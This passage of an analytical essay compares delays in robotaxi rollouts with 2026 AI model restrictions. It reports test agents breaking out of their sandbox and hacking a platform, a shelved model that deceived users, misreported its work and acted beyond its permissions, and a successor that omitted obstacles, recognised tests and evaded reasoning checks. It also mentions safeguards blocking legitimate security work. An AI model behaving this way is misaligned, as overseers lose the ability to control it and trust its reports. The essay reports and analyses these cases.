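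### Cruise's withdrawal

Cruise came closest to the premature release that the competition explanation predicts. In August 2023 California allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, and Cruise was already expanding to other cities.

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is normally right after a collision, and rare exceptions like this one take the longest to prepare for. Three weeks later California suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then stopped its driverless rides nationwide. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing growing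 competition and the time and money needed to expand.

Rivalry may have encouraged Cruise to expand before its cars were ready, although a company with no rival would also have wanted revenue from its investment. Cruise's early start didn't last, but its failure didn't close the market to Waymo, which kept its permits and continued to expand. The timing model by Choi and colleagues allows for this outcome when two products' risks are only loosely linked.

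Competition also helped push General Motors out of the robotaxi market, because it had less reason to spend billions more when Waymo was far ahead. Waymo, which had taken longer over reliability, was still carrying passengers.

### Models with restricted features

Driverless cars came late because they didn't work well enough. In 2026, companies restricted some AI models because they were too good at finding flaws in computer security. Defenders need that skill to repair their systems, but attackers can use it to break in. In April, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI had to decide that summer whether to do the same with GPT-6 Astra.

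The main events after that came quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slows Astra's release because of its hacking ability |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra's most advanced security features will go to a small group first |
| 28 September | News breaks that OpenAI has shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model |
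| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5.2 to verified organisations |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds that trigger extra precautions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. After testing Astra with automated benchmarks and expert-led assessments, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach this level. The company said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections.

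The danger had become more concrete in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra wasn't involved. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to improve its defences. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading laboratory had previously committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of its cyber capabilities.

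The restrictions were narrow. OpenAI sold Astra for general use but trained it to refuse dangerous security requests. In tests designed to trick the models into helping, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI opened advanced security work to a group of testers first and planned to add more defenders later.

A refusal rate of 91.5% isn't enough on its own, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. OpenAI therefore added systems that check the model's output, monitor accounts across several conversations and stop suspicious activity. The last few failures were the hardest to prevent, as they were with driverless cars.

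### Why the restriction cost little

Anthropic's November releases are the clearest example of a company restricting a capability it already had. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same price, $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $40 per million written. Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it only to organisations that pass its checks and to certain corporate customers. Since both versions cost the same, Anthropic wasn't using the restriction to sell a premium product.

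Restricting a feature can also increase profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would earn $5 billion a year from general use and another $200 million from unrestricted security work, but opening the security features to everyone would add $1 billion in expected legal and other costs. A company that cares only about profit would restrict those features. It would also work hard on the safeguards, because without them it might have to hold back the whole model and lose the $5 billion.

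On this account, competition gave OpenAI a strong reason to finish Astra's protection quickly and restrict only what it had to, but didn't push the company to release Astra without protection. The delay lasted a matter of weeks, which fits this explanation.

Part of the problem was technical, though. If a company could reliably tell defenders from attackers, it could give every defender full access. OpenAI expected its safeguards to slow or block some legitimate work at launch, including defensive security work. Anthropic said Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version. As such errors become rarer, companies can give users more of the capability without accepting more risk.

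### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems team, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system does what people intend. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, citing the Wall Street Journal.

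The tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to report accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but that evidently didn't guarantee good behaviour in the next version.

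Jain also described a trade-off, which Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains. The new model was less "lazy", meaning it gave up less often on difficult tasks, but a model that keeps trying may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Customers who hand over long tasks want persistence, so training for it may have contributed to the failure.

Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra hurt OpenAI less than the headlines suggested. GPT-6 Astra was still on sale, and OpenAI's list of releases shows that GPT-6.1 Sol came out one day after the news broke. OpenAI described Sol as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price. GPT-6 reached ordinary ChatGPT users on 7 October, and another model followed on 26 October. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it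 further. Customers waited about seven weeks for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Whether a failed alignment test is a technical difficulty

Technical difficulty includes making a capability reliable enough to use, and GPT-6.1 Astra had a reliability problem. OpenAI wanted to sell an agent that could finish long tasks without supervision, and an agent that misreports its work or exceeds its permissions does that job badly. If the agent exceeded its permissions in only one task in 1,000, customers running a million tasks a day would have 1,000 incidents a day. OpenAI responded with more training, as it would if the model wrote faulty code.

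The opposing argument is that the model could do the work and OpenAI chose not to sell it. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but OpenAI set that bar, and nothing in the technology determines how much deception is too much. A developer with lower standards might have released the same model in October and described it as an improvement in persistence.

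Both arguments are partly right. How often a model deceives its user depends on the technology and the training. The company sets a limit on how much deception it will accept, based on its customers, its rivals, the law and its own ethical standards. Competition can directly affect that limit, even when it has no effect on how often the model deceives.

The next release shows why the pass mark matters. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, according to OpenAI's safety document, GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much worse in GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept it. Outsiders can't tell which, because OpenAI hasn't published comparable scores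 for GPT-6.1.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and it was better at evading some checks on its written reasoning. thezvi argues that such tests will become more misleading over time. If so, alignment will become harder to verify as models improve, and passing them will be weaker evidence that a model is ready.

### What caused each delay

One way to separate the causes is to ask what would have ended each wait sooner.

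| Case | Main cause | What would have ended it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis before 2020 | Inability | Cars that handled rare situations |
| Cruise after October 2023 | Inability, then a regulator's loss of trust | Safer cars and fuller disclosure |
| Waymo's freeway rides, November 2026 | Inability, enforced by a regulator | Reliable driving around roadworks |
| Security features of Astra and Mythos | Risk of misuse | A reliable way to identify attackers |
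| GPT-6.1 Astra | Failure to meet OpenAI's own standard | More training or a lower standard |

Liability probably contributed to the restrictions on AI models, but it is hard to separate from concern about harm. OpenAI was facing a lawsuit from Florida's attorney general, who had asked a court to stop the company from releasing new models without outside safety checks. A Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was scheduled for the same week as the news about GPT-6.1. A company in that position would want to avoid another accident even if it cared only about its legal costs.

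Publicity is a weaker explanation, and it more plausibly shaped how OpenAI described its decisions than what it decided. Warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises it, and shelving a model can make a company look responsible. But a publicity stunt wouldn't need weeks of paused training, and a company is unlikely to want news of a failed product just before a developer conference. The news about GPT-6.1 also invited an easy comparison with Anthropic, which released its Sonnet 5.5 model the same day.

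### Signs of pressure in the other direction

Other decisions in 2026 suggest that rivalry weakened the companies' willingness to wait. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. In February it withdrew that promise, and under the new policy it wouldn't necessarily pause if it lacked a clear lead over its competitors. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the world might become less safe.

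The argument may be correct, but it makes a company's caution depend on its rivals. Askell and colleagues list this among the obstacles to cooperation, because each company has less reason to wait if it expects the others to go ahead. Anthropic also benefits from a rule that lets it keep selling, so its claim that the rule is safer needs independent support.

The companies' positions changed quickly. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic had just argued publicly that its existing precautions were good enough for it to maintain its pace, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow development of the most advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Reuters reports that Altman and Musk endorsed the idea.

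These statements aren't necessarily inconsistent, because a company can think its own safeguards are adequate and still worry about everyone else's. But the companies all have a stake in what they say. A company that expects to stay ahead loses little by slowing down if its rivals do too. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear that a company is both ahead of its rivals and careful.

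The companies' releases are better evidence than their statements. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI launched new leading models within ten days of each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra appeared days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, and that OpenAI had only recently resumed training its most capable systems after cutting off their internet access. The dates don't prove that OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, since the model may simply have been ready. But two months after the leaders of both companies agreed that the industry should slow down, both were still releasing more capable models.
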